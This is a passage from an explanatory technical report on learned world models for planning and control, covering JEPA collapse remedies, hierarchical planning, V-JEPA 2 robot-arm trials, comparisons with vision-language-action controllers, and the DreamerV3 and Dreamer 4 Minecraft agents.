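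The latent variable z has to be limited in how much information it can hold. If it can hold as much as s_y, the predictor can ignore the first video and copy s_y from z, which gives zero error without learning anything about cars. LeCun suggests limiting z to a few values or adding noise to it, among other options, but leaves open which works best. When the agent plans, it has no second video from which to infer z, so it has to consider several values. With two possibilities at each of ten steps, one plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible futures. The planner would have to work from a sample of them, and it could avoid risk by penalizing plans whose cost varies a lot across the sample.

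### Collapse and its remedies

A JEPA has a much easier way to reduce its error to zero, because both encoders can output a list of zeros for every video and the predictor can then output zeros too. Researchers call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the representation varies, but only in a few directions, as if a list of 500 numbers contained only copies of two numbers that change from video to video. Ordinary pixel prediction avoids the problem because the target is a real image, which training cannot change.

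One remedy, contrastive training, pushes apart the representations of mismatched pairs of videos. LeCun argues against it because the number of mismatched pairs it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the representation.

Meta's first JEPAs relied on a slowly updated target encoder instead. Training adjusts the predictor and the encoder for x, but it does not adjust the encoder for y directly. After each step, the target encoder's weights move a little way towards those of the other encoder, for example

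new target weights = 0.99 × old target weights + 0.01 × weights of the other encoder

In practice this usually keeps the two encoders from both outputting zeros. But a constant output would still give an error of zero, so the loss doesn't rule out collapse, and the method needs careful tuning. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for such safeguards to Whac-A-Mole.

In the 2022 paper LeCun favoured a method called VICReg, which penalizes badly spread representations directly. Leaving out a small constant, Terver and colleagues write its two penalties as

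variance: (1/D) Σ_j max(0, 1 − σ_j)

covariance: 1/(D(D − 1)) Σ_i≠j C_ij²

Here D is the number of components in the representation, σ_j is the standard deviation of component j across a batch of examples, and C_ij is the covariance of components i and j. An encoder might represent four images as (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both components vary enough, so the variance penalty is zero. But the second component only repeats the first, so the covariance penalty is positive. If the encoder instead represents the images as (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both penalties are zero and each image has a different representation.

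Balestriero and LeCun give an example that these penalties would miss. If the representations lie along two crossed lines, like the letter X, both components can have the right spread and zero covariance even though most of the space is empty. Their own loss, SIGReg, compares the whole shape with an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points that is densest in the middle and has the same spread in every direction. SIGReg projects the points onto a line in a random direction and measures how far their distribution along it is from a standard bell curve. If the line runs along one arm of the X, all the points on the other arm land on a single spot, and the loss is high.

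A mathematical theorem guarantees that if every such shadow is a standard bell curve, the cloud has the target shape. Nobody can test every direction, so SIGReg draws new ones at each training step. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 fresh directions per step could beat a fixed set of thousands. The full loss has only one weight, λ, to set:

L = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg

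They used this loss to train an encoder without labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A linear classifier using the encoder's representations then sorted the photographs into 1,000 categories with 79% accuracy.

Having one weight makes tuning easier, but a poor choice can still sharply reduce accuracy. When Terver and colleagues trained encoders on small images from ten categories, accuracy with SIGReg ranged from 91% at the best weight they tried to 27% at the worst. With VICReg, it ranged from 90% to 10%, no better than guessing. The initial learning rate can matter too. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) warns that starting with a low rate can let the representation collapse before SIGReg takes effect.

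Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute LeJEPA's target of a round Gaussian cloud of representations. They found that encoders trained with LeJEPA do not produce such a cloud. They also argue that it would be undesirable, because the prediction loss links the length of a representation to its direction, while a round Gaussian cloud requires the two to be independent. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their results challenge LeJEPA's theory and speed but not its final accuracy.

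A more serious problem for an agent is that representations can be well distributed and still hold the wrong information. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a model with SIGReg on recordings of robot arms in many different rooms. The encoder represented the room and dropped the arm, because the room is easy to predict from one frame to the next, and planning failed completely. They fixed this by adding a loss that trains a network to work out the robot's action from two successive representations, which is impossible if the arm is missing from them. Terver and colleagues use the same kind of loss, and without it their navigation agent's success rate fell from 97% to 1%.

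Balestriero and LeCun's proof that the Gaussian cloud is best applies when nothing is known about the future tasks. Someone building a robot knows that its arm matters more than the wallpaper, and the extra loss adds that knowledge to the training.

### Planning at several levels

An agent cannot predict far ahead in small steps. LeCun gives the example of a commute. To get to work, a person drives to the station and catches a train. Driving to the station involves leaving the house and starting the car, and leaving the house involves standing up and walking to the door. These actions break down further into commands to the muscles, one every millisecond. An hour's journey would need 3.6 million commands, and nobody could plan them all before leaving. A driver can predict the exact path of her car for a few seconds but not for half an hour, because the path depends on traffic lights and pedestrians.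 She can still predict roughly when she will arrive.

LeCun therefore stacks one JEPA on top of another. The lower one predicts a short time ahead in detail. The upper one takes the lower one's representations as its input, drops the details that nobody can forecast for long, and predicts further ahead. Planning starts at the top. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the upper level chooses large steps that minimise

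‖ŝ_H − g‖²

where ŝ_H is the last state it predicts and g is its representation of the goal. Its first predicted state, ŝ₁, becomes the subgoal for the level below, which chooses smaller actions to minimise

‖E(ẑ) − ŝ₁‖²

Here ẑ is the state the lower level predicts, and the encoder E turns it into an upper-level representation. The lower level therefore has to match only what that representation contains. For example, if the subgoal is to be at the station, it does not matter which foot gets there first.

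Planning in stages also makes the search much smaller. With four options at each of 12 moves, a single-level planner has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, plans to consider. If an upper level picks three subgoals from four options each, and the lower level plans four moves towards each subgoal, the total is 4³ + 3 × 4⁴ = 832. But the upper level may pick a subgoal that the lower level cannot reach, such as catching a train that leaves too soon. LeCun calls this top-down process greedy and suggests that it would be better to adjust the plans at all levels together.

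Zhang and colleagues, who include LeCun, tested the idea in four simulated environments. The largest gain came in a maze that a four-legged robot must cross using camera images. The agent's success rate was 18% with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, but fell to 63% with four. The three-level agent used less computation for planning than the single-level one. The upper levels retained the robot's position in the maze but not how its legs were bent.

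This loss of detail helped the planner. In the bottom-level representation, almost every place in the maze was about equally far from the goal, so the cost didn't indicate which way to go until the robot was close. In the upper representations, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. To test how much this mattered, the researchers planned with the bottom level alone but measured distance in the second level's representation. The success rate was 31%, so the better measure of distance helped even when the agent didn't split the task into stages.

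The results were weaker for handling objects, which matters because most housework involves doing so. In the two simulated object-handling tasks, the upper levels dropped little detail, probably because the arm and the object move at similar speeds. Planning in stages still helped a robot move a cube, but adding a third level made the agent much worse at pushing a T-shaped block. The researchers blame short recordings, which left the three-level model with only 58% as many training examples as the single-level model.

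### The parts that existed by late 2026

Researchers built the predictor first. In 2023, Meta introduced I-JEPA, which learned from still images. V-JEPA extended the method to video in 2024, and V-JEPA 2 added predictions that depend on a robot's actions. Zhang and colleagues built the hierarchy in October 2026.

In November, *WARP-JEPA* (2026) took a step towards the habits LeCun wanted. According to the paper, the hierarchical planner starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds, all before the agent moves. WARP-JEPA replaces these rounds with a network that proposes plans in a single pass. This is close to LeCun's suggestion that a policy should draft plans, although the world model still has to pick the best one.

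The table compares the 2022 design with these systems.

| Part of the design | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| JEPA for images and video | Built |
| World model that takes actions into account | Built |
| Planning by search over actions | Built, with a goal image in place of a full cost module |
| Hierarchy of JEPAs | Built in simulation; scored only offline on robot recordings |
| Policy that drafts plans | Early version in WARP-JEPA |
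| Latent variable for unknown events | Missing from the hierarchical system, which predicts a single future |
| Intrinsic cost and trainable critic | Missing from the hierarchical system |
| Memory with an entry for each object | Missing; the predictor uses a short run of recent states |
| Configurator | Missing; researchers choose the goal and the length of the steps |

"Offline" means Zhang and colleagues compared the planned arm movements with those a human operator had made in the same recording. No robot carried out the plans. A next step they name is a test on a physical robot, which could correct its course as it moved.

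These systems differ greatly from the agent LeCun described because they lack its cost module. The hierarchical planner receives an image of the goal and chooses actions that reduce the distance to it. Its objective doesn't include protecting a battery or avoiding anything unless a researcher adds a term for it. Its results therefore provide no evidence on whether a fixed intrinsic cost and a learned critic would work well together.

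LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal, mainly because he could not say how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. The upper level of the hierarchy now partly solves this problem, since its predictions serve as subgoals. But someone still has to supply a picture of the final goal, and for many tasks no such picture exists. For example, a person who asks a robot to tidy the kitchen does not know exactly where every cup will end up. Zhang and colleagues suggest linking the upper levels to language, so that a user could state the goal in words.

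## V-JEPA 2 and robots that plan from video

Zhang and colleagues tested their hierarchical planner only in simulation and on recordings, but a simpler JEPA had controlled physical robot arms more than a year earlier. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on internet video, added a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account, and used the system to make robot arms pick up and move objects in two laboratories. The team worked mainly at Meta and included LeCun.

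### A million hours of video, then 62 hours of robot recordings

In the first stage, the network learns from unlabeled video. It receives each clip with parts hidden and predicts the representations of those parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target representations, as in Meta's earlier JEPAs. The training set held more than a million hours of video, nearly all from YouTube, and a million still images. The largest encoder has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

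Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six recognition tests by only 1 percentage point. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5 points. Longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4 points, for an average of 88.2%. But these tests measure how well the model recognizes what an image or clip shows, so they provide little evidence of how much a robot would benefit from more video.

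After the first stage, the model can fill gaps in a video but cannot predict the effect of a command to a robot. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters, called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". They trained it on less than 62 hours of Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people operate a Franka robot arm by remote control. They did not use labels showing what the task was or whether the attempt succeeded. The predictor receives the encoded frame, the position of the robot's hand and an action made up of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It uses these to predict the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later.

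The system was trained on more than 16,000 hours of ordinary video for each hour of robot recordings. Only 168 hours of the ordinary video in total came from a first-person collection. This weakens the argument that world models will depend on scarce first-person recordings, at least for simple tabletop tasks.

The encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. That makes 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 in the image itself. This representation is easier to predict than pixels, but its size makes planning take more computing time.

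### One control cycle

Someone first gives the robot a picture of the result they want. The encoder turns the current camera image into a representation z and the goal picture into z_g. The planner then looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the position of the hand and P is the predicted representation after T steps. The bars mean that the planner takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, ignores the sign and adds up the results.

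The planner finds a good action with the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated guessing. In the timed trials, it planned only one step ahead. It drew 800 random actions from a bell curve, predicted the result of each and kept the few with the lowest scores. It then moved the centre of the curve to the average of those few, matched the width to their spread, and drew again. If the hand had to move right, the best guesses in the first round might average 4 cm to the right, and the second round would search around that point. After ten rounds, the arm carried out the action at the centre of the curve, the camera took a new image, and the cycle started again.

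The researchers limited each action to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the recordings and the predictor is less reliable for them. This limit is a simple protection against model exploitation. Replanning after every action also makes up for crude forecasts. In one test the correct movement was 10 cm, but the lowest score was at about 5 cm. A planner with that error still moves the hand in the right direction and can cover the remaining distance in later cycles.

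Each action took 16 seconds to compute on a single graphics card. Moving an object to a new place took 18 actions, so the arm was idle for a total of almost five minutes during planning.

### The trials in two laboratories

Neither laboratory appears in the Droid recordings, and the researchers did no further training there. Each arm had one ordinary camera. The researchers ran ten trials of every task in each laboratory, varying the objects and starting positions.

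The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo and Cosmos, after training both further on Droid. Octo is a controller that copies recorded demonstrations and had already learned from more than a million of them. Cosmos is Nvidia's video generator and had already learned from 20 million hours of video. The researchers used Cosmos as a world model with the same kind of search, but tested it in only one of the laboratories.

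| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, Lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% | Not reported | 60% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% | Not reported | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

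The lead over Octo with the cup is too large to explain by chance, but the individual percentages are imprecise. Sixteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. Oddly, the arm picked up and placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25% of the trials that tested grasping alone. Different goal images or chance might explain this.

Cosmos needed four minutes per action, even though its planner tried only 80 actions per round instead of 800. The comparison supports LeCun's view that planning by generating video takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show how well Cosmos would do with 800 actions per round.

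The success rates for picking up and placing objects also depended on people dividing the task into steps beforehand. The researchers gave the robot three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. The planner worked towards the first for four actions, the second for ten and the third for four.

Assran and colleagues acknowledge that without these intermediate pictures the task needs longer plans, which their system handles poorly because errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows rapidly. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Camera position matters because the model has to infer from the image which way a command will move the arm, and the robot's base is often out of view. They also note that people would rather state a goal in words than supply a picture.

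### Planning without the intermediate pictures

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by a team from Meta and several universities, tested a robot that was given only the final picture. With the single-level V-JEPA 2-AC planner, its success rate at picking up and placing an object fell to 0%. To move a cup, the hand may first have to travel away from its final position, which makes the scene look less like the goal, so a planner that looks only a short way ahead scores this detour as a mistake.

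The researchers added a second predictor that covers up to four seconds at a time. A network compresses a sequence of arm commands into a code of four numbers, called a macro-action, and the upper planner searches over these codes. The first state it predicts becomes the lower planner's subgoal, as in the later H-JEPA, but here both levels use the same representation. With this addition, the arm placed the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%. It also opened or closed drawers in 70% of trials, compared with 30% for the single-level planner. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or came from misjudged depth.

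The hierarchy makes longer tasks easier but doesn't remove the problem. The team added it to DINO-WM, an earlier world model, and tested it on Push-T, a standard simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Success rose from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away.

*FF-JEPA* (2026) does not use a goal picture. Its upper planner learns from unlabelled demonstrations which subgoals usually come next. This is closer to what a household robot would need, but the results are preliminary and come only from Push-T.

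### Smaller and faster models

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of the design matter in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and developed a model that beat both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC at navigation and at handling objects. The comparison was largely within Meta, which had also built V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues later followed that study in their software library by training the predictor on forecasts several steps long. In the library's video test, about four steps worked best.

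*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a much smaller system. The model has 15 million parameters and can be trained on one graphics card in a few hours. It learns its encoder and predictor together, using only a prediction error and the SIGReg loss to prevent collapse. It represents each image with just 192 numbers. LeCun is a co-author, but no author lists his startup, AMI Labs, as an affiliation.

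The short representation makes planning fast. LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which predicts the output of a large image encoder that stays fixed during training. In the authors' simulated tests, LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM at Push-T and at moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated robot, and also lost at the easiest task, moving between two rooms. The authors suspect that SIGReg caused the two-room result, because it spreads the representation over many dimensions when the task needs very few.

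Planning can also be fast with a larger representation. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as six separate parts with 128 numbers each, a step towards the memory LeCun proposed in 2022, which would have an entry for each object. Its model succeeded in 89% of Push-T trials, close to DINO-WM's rate, and ran 50 trials in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own starting positions, distances and training settings. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping LeWorldModel's main networks and test procedure. Under those conditions, Sub-JEPA, a related model, scored 91% on the two-room task but 64% on Push-T.

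The results that Lanji, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *UniJEPA* need more caution. They trained one model to predict both how an image changes when its colours or brightness change and how a scene changes over time. They report a planning success rate of 75.8%, compared with 74.6% for DINO-WM, 71.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 68.9% for LeWorldModel. The lead over DINO-WM is small, and the tests used existing recordings and control tasks, not a physical robot. They also report that LeWorldModel is only 4 times faster than DINO-WM, while Maes and colleagues found it up to 48 times faster. Different test settings could explain this difference in speed, but the comparison is weak evidence that UniJEPA plans better until another group repeats it.

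### Representations that leave out the effect of an action

LeWorldModel's small representation can also leave out important information. Maes and colleagues measured the error in its predictions of what would happen next. The error jumped when an object suddenly appeared somewhere else, but hardly changed when an object changed colour. This suggests that the model mainly represents where objects are.

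Planning was much more sensitive to appearance. In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added grainy noise to the camera images, and LeWorldModel succeeded in only 15.3% of Push-T trials, compared with 81.5% for their modified version. They had trained the modified version on milder noise, which may explain part of the gain. But it also did better when they made the colours more intense, a change it had not been trained on. It succeeded in 62% of those trials, and LeWorldModel in 14%.

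Qiao and colleagues blame the prediction loss, which favours whatever is easy to predict. The robot arm that vanished from an early version of H-JEPA is an extreme case. In a milder case, the model makes almost the same prediction for two different pushes, and SIGReg does not penalize this. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls the problem "physical representation laziness".

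The usual remedy is to add information during training. Qiao and colleagues use an action-recovery loss like the one that fixed H-JEPA. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring* adds physical quantities as training targets, which improved planning most clearly when data were limited. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) ties the representation to measurements of the robot's physical state. All three methods need data that ordinary internet video doesn't contain, so they can be applied to the robot recordings but not to the million hours of video. If they prove essential, developers may need more robot data than the 62 hours used for V-JEPA 2.

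A representation can also hold the right information in an unhelpful form. The planner treats distance between representations as distance from the goal, but *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two can differ. A block might be in nearly the right place but at the wrong angle, and the distance between representations might hardly reflect the error. The researchers, at Boston University and the games company Unity, reshaped the representation to correct for this and improved on LeWorldModel in both navigation and object handling.

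*AdaJEPA* deals with bad forecasts while the agent is working. After each group of actions, the agent compares its forecast with the result, adjusts the model's weights and plans again. Even one adjustment per cycle improved success substantially. Such an agent keeps learning as it works, unlike today's language models.

Most of this work still takes place in simulation. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which combines a JEPA with a network that proposes actions, lists real-world data as its next step. It adds that planning is still slow and needs a goal.

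### The comparison with vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are robot controllers built from language models. They can take a goal in words, such as "put the cup on the plate". Developers usually train them to copy recorded demonstrations. In the basic design, the controller doesn't predict the results of its actions or compare alternatives.

*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as the backbone of the leading robot controllers of this type, but argues that language is a poor medium for physical detail. For example, it would be very hard to describe exactly how a gripper touches a piece of cloth. This is a good argument against learning to handle cloth from text, but a weaker one against a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements instead of sentences and can learn about contact from demonstrations.

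*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* includes a direct comparison on Franka arms. The team tested Octo and two controllers from the company Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST-DROID and π0.5-DROID.

| System | Goal given as | Pick and place, cup | Pick and place, box | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | Image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% | Not reported |
| π0.5-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% | Not reported |
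| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | Image | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | Image | 70% | 60% | 70% |

With the cup, the hierarchical planner and π0.5-DROID differed by only one success in 50 trials. The gap was much larger with the box, at 30 successes to 18. But the 50 trials were ten arrangements run five times each, and the researchers found that the repeats usually ended the same way. The evidence is therefore closer to ten independent tests than to 50.

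The planner also had more information about the goal, since it received an image of the finished scene and the final position of the robot's hand, while the π controllers received only words. But it had learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings, which the paper puts at roughly 1/77 of the competing systems' training data. That ratio seems to leave out the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2's encoder, but it still matters because robot recordings are much more expensive than internet video.

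Meta's earlier trials against Octo were more equal in that both systems received image goals and trained on Droid. But the two systems had trained on very different data before that, and the researchers chose a camera position that suited their experiments. Octo was also a weak baseline. In the 2026 trials it never placed the cup, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in 68% of attempts.

Assran and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of people cooking, adding a small classifier to predict the action that would begin one second later. It scored 39.7 on a measure that allows five guesses, against 27.6 for PlausiVL, a system built on a language model with eight times as many parameters. The test involved no robot and no planning. The researchers also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and reported leading results for a model of its size on several tests of answering questions about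 videos.

None of these tests compares the two routes on equal terms. For that, an outside laboratory would have to train both systems on the same robot recordings, give them the same goals in words and in pictures, and use longer tasks. The arms worked in unfamiliar rooms, which is some evidence of generalisation, but they always stood at a table and moved one object or one drawer, and the π controllers have no reported drawer results. The tests therefore don't show which route copes better with a chore that has many steps, such as clearing a table and loading a dishwasher.

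## The Dreamer agents, which learn inside their own predictions

V-JEPA 2's planner searched for 16 seconds before each action, while the robot arms it controlled stood still. A Dreamer agent can act almost at once because it has already trained on sequences that its world model predicted.

In 2018, according to Wang and colleagues, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a simple controller inside a learned model of its environment. Danijar Hafner and colleagues then built PlaNet, which used such a model for planning, followed by the Dreamer series, whose agents practise inside the model. The first Dreamer handled only continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot. DreamerV2 surpassed human performance on Atari games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns many kinds of task without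 retuning.

### The training loop

DreamerV3 consists of a world model and two smaller networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. One of its tests was Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks, dig up materials and craft tools.

The agent first plays the game. The encoder turns each image into a representation, z_t. A recurrent network keeps a memory, h_t, which it updates at each step using the previous memory, representation and action. The actor uses h_t and z_t to choose the next action. A buffer stores up to five million steps of this experience.

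The algorithm then draws 16 recorded stretches of 64 steps each and trains the world model on them with three losses:

- The prediction loss is high when the model fails to rebuild the image, predict the reward or tell whether the game continues.
- The dynamics loss is high when the model, working only from its memory, makes a poor guess at the representation the encoder will produce from the next image.
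- The representation loss measures the same gap but adjusts the encoder, so that its output becomes easier to predict. It has a weight of 0.1, against 1 for each of the others, since too much pressure to be predictable would strip out useful detail.

Rebuilding the image also guards against the collapse that JEPAs are prone to. When Hafner and colleagues switched off different training signals, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on rebuilding the image and much less on predicting rewards. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes effort, at least in games, where a few pixels can matter a lot. However, reconstruction may not be necessary, since *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a version of Dreamer that learns without it.

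Next, the agent practises. Starting from recorded states, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts the representations and rewards that follow, for 15 steps. The decoder plays no part in this. To score the sequence, the algorithm works backwards from the last state, T, and calculates a predicted return for each earlier one:

R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_t₊₁], with R_T = v_T

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, and c_t is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends. The discount γ, set at 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less. The weight λ, set at 0.95, makes the return depend mostly on the rest of the predicted sequence and only a little on the critic's estimate.

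Suppose a sequence has three states. In the first, the agent walks up to a tree and gets no reward. In the second, it collects a log and gets a reward of 1. The critic values the third state at 2 and each of the first two at 1. Then R₃ = 2, R₂ = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 2) ≈ 2.94, and R₁ = 0.997 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 2.94) ≈ 2.84. The critic's estimate for the first state was only 1, so training raises it and makes the actor more likely to walk up to trees. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying other actions.

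The agent then goes back to the game with the improved actor. If the actor has learned to exploit a mistake in the world model, that strategy will fail in the real game, and the new recordings will help correct the model.

Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so each practice sequence covers only three quarters of a second, while experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic has to estimate the rewards that come after the sequence ends. But each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of play) counts for only about 5% of its value (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agent therefore depends on smaller rewards along the way.

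### How much real experience practice saves

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trained on each recorded step 32 times on average. If a 15-step predicted sequence starts from every replayed step, each real step produces 32 × 15 = 480 predicted ones. The agent played for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours, so it would have practised on 48 billion predicted steps. Playing that many steps in the game at normal speed would take 76 years.

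The agent learns less from a predicted step than from a real one, because the model can be wrong and many sequences start from the same recorded states. The measured saving in data is therefore much smaller than 480-fold. On DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million steps than two earlier agents did after a billion. That is about a tenfold saving, though Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier agents were not designed to use little data.

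Learning from less play takes more computation. In tests on two environments, agents performed better when they trained more on each recorded step. Larger networks also performed better and needed less play. Robots wear out, break things and can't run faster than real time, so adding computation is often cheaper than running the robot for longer.

### The DreamerV3 results

Reinforcement-learning systems usually need retuning for each new kind of task. The researchers ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots. But they varied the amount of training per recorded step, and used a smaller network for the simulated robots because it was faster and did just as well.

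DreamerV3 beat PPO, a widely used general algorithm, in every group. It also beat specialised systems in most groups, but only matched the best one on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It trailed EfficientZero, a more complicated system, in a test that allowed two hours of play per Atari game.

Finding a diamond in Minecraft means obtaining 12 items, starting with a log and including several tools, in a world that differs in every game. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe DreamerV3 as the first algorithm, to their knowledge, to do this from scratch, without human recordings or a staged series of lessons. They trained ten agents, each on a single Nvidia A100 graphics card for about nine days, and all ten found at least one diamond. But by the end of training,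 the agents found one in only 0.4% of games.

Scientific American (2025) compared those "nine days of continuous play" with the 20 to 30 minutes an expert takes. The actual gap is larger, because 64 copies of the game ran in parallel and produced about 58 days of play in that time.

VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, had collected diamonds after learning from human recordings and then training on 720 graphics cards for nine days. DreamerV3 learned without human examples, but it played an easier version of the game. It received a list of everything it was carrying and could craft items with ready-made commands, while VPT had to use a mouse and keyboard. People had also chosen 12 items that lead to a diamond, and DreamerV3 earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each one in a game.

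### Dreamer 4 and learning only from recordings

DreamerV3 had to make mistakes in the real game to learn. Training a car this way would be dangerous, and training a robot this way would be expensive. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which trained without live play. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players using a mouse and keyboard, and entered the game only for the final test.

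Dreamer 4 needs a better world model than DreamerV3 because it never collects new experience that would expose a false forecast. It has 2 billion parameters, compared with 200 million in DreamerV3's main network, and the researchers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. Its world model is a video generator that starts each frame as random noise and cleans it up in several passes. In an early version, cutting the passes from 64 to 4 made the generator 11 times faster but raised a standard measure of video error from 306 to 875. A training method that teaches the network to take large cleaning steps reduced the error to 329, and further changes reduced it to 57. The finished model produces about 21 frames a second on one graphics card, slightly faster than the game runs.

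Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. It then also learns to predict, for a given task, what a player would do and when a reward will arrive. In the last phase, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on predicted sequences, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The penalty partly makes up for the lack of testing in the actual game, because it discourages strange actions that score well only because the model is faulty. The researchers also guarded against over-optimistic predictions by training the video prediction on ordinary recordings, without favouring the stretches in which players succeeded.

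The table shows the percentage of 1,000 one-hour games in which each agent obtained each item. The Gemma 3 controller is a vision-language-action model that the researchers built from Google's Gemma 3. "Before practice" means that Dreamer 4 had only imitated the recordings.

| Item | VPT, recordings only | Gemma 3 controller | Dreamer 4 before practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
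| Planks | 65.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
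| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Practice made no difference to the easy items, which the agent had already mastered through imitation, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29%. The diamond figure is based on seven successes in 1,000 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 1.4%. The figure is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3's games lasted 30 minutes and had simpler controls.

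Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in about 290 games but went on to find a diamond in only seven of them. One reason may be that the world model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, which is too short to help much in a long search through tunnels. Hafner and colleagues call the world model far from a full copy of the game and note that items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Still, a person playing inside the generated game completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model.

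The comparison with the Gemma 3 controller bears on the off-ramp claim. Both agents imitated the same players. Even before it practised, the world-model agent, which had first learned to predict video, did better at every item except the diamond, which neither agent found at that stage. But the world model had seen all the Minecraft recordings in its first phase, while the researchers trained the Gemma controller only on the stretches most relevant to the tasks and gave it no reinforcement learning. The same team built both agents. The result favours world models for this kind of control, but it doesn't show how well a language-model company could do if it tried.

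*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that now covers Dreamer 4, points out that Dreamer 4 is trained similarly to language models, first on a large and varied set of recordings and then by reinforcement learning on generated sequences. If the resemblance holds, companies that train language models already have much of the experience needed to train such agents.

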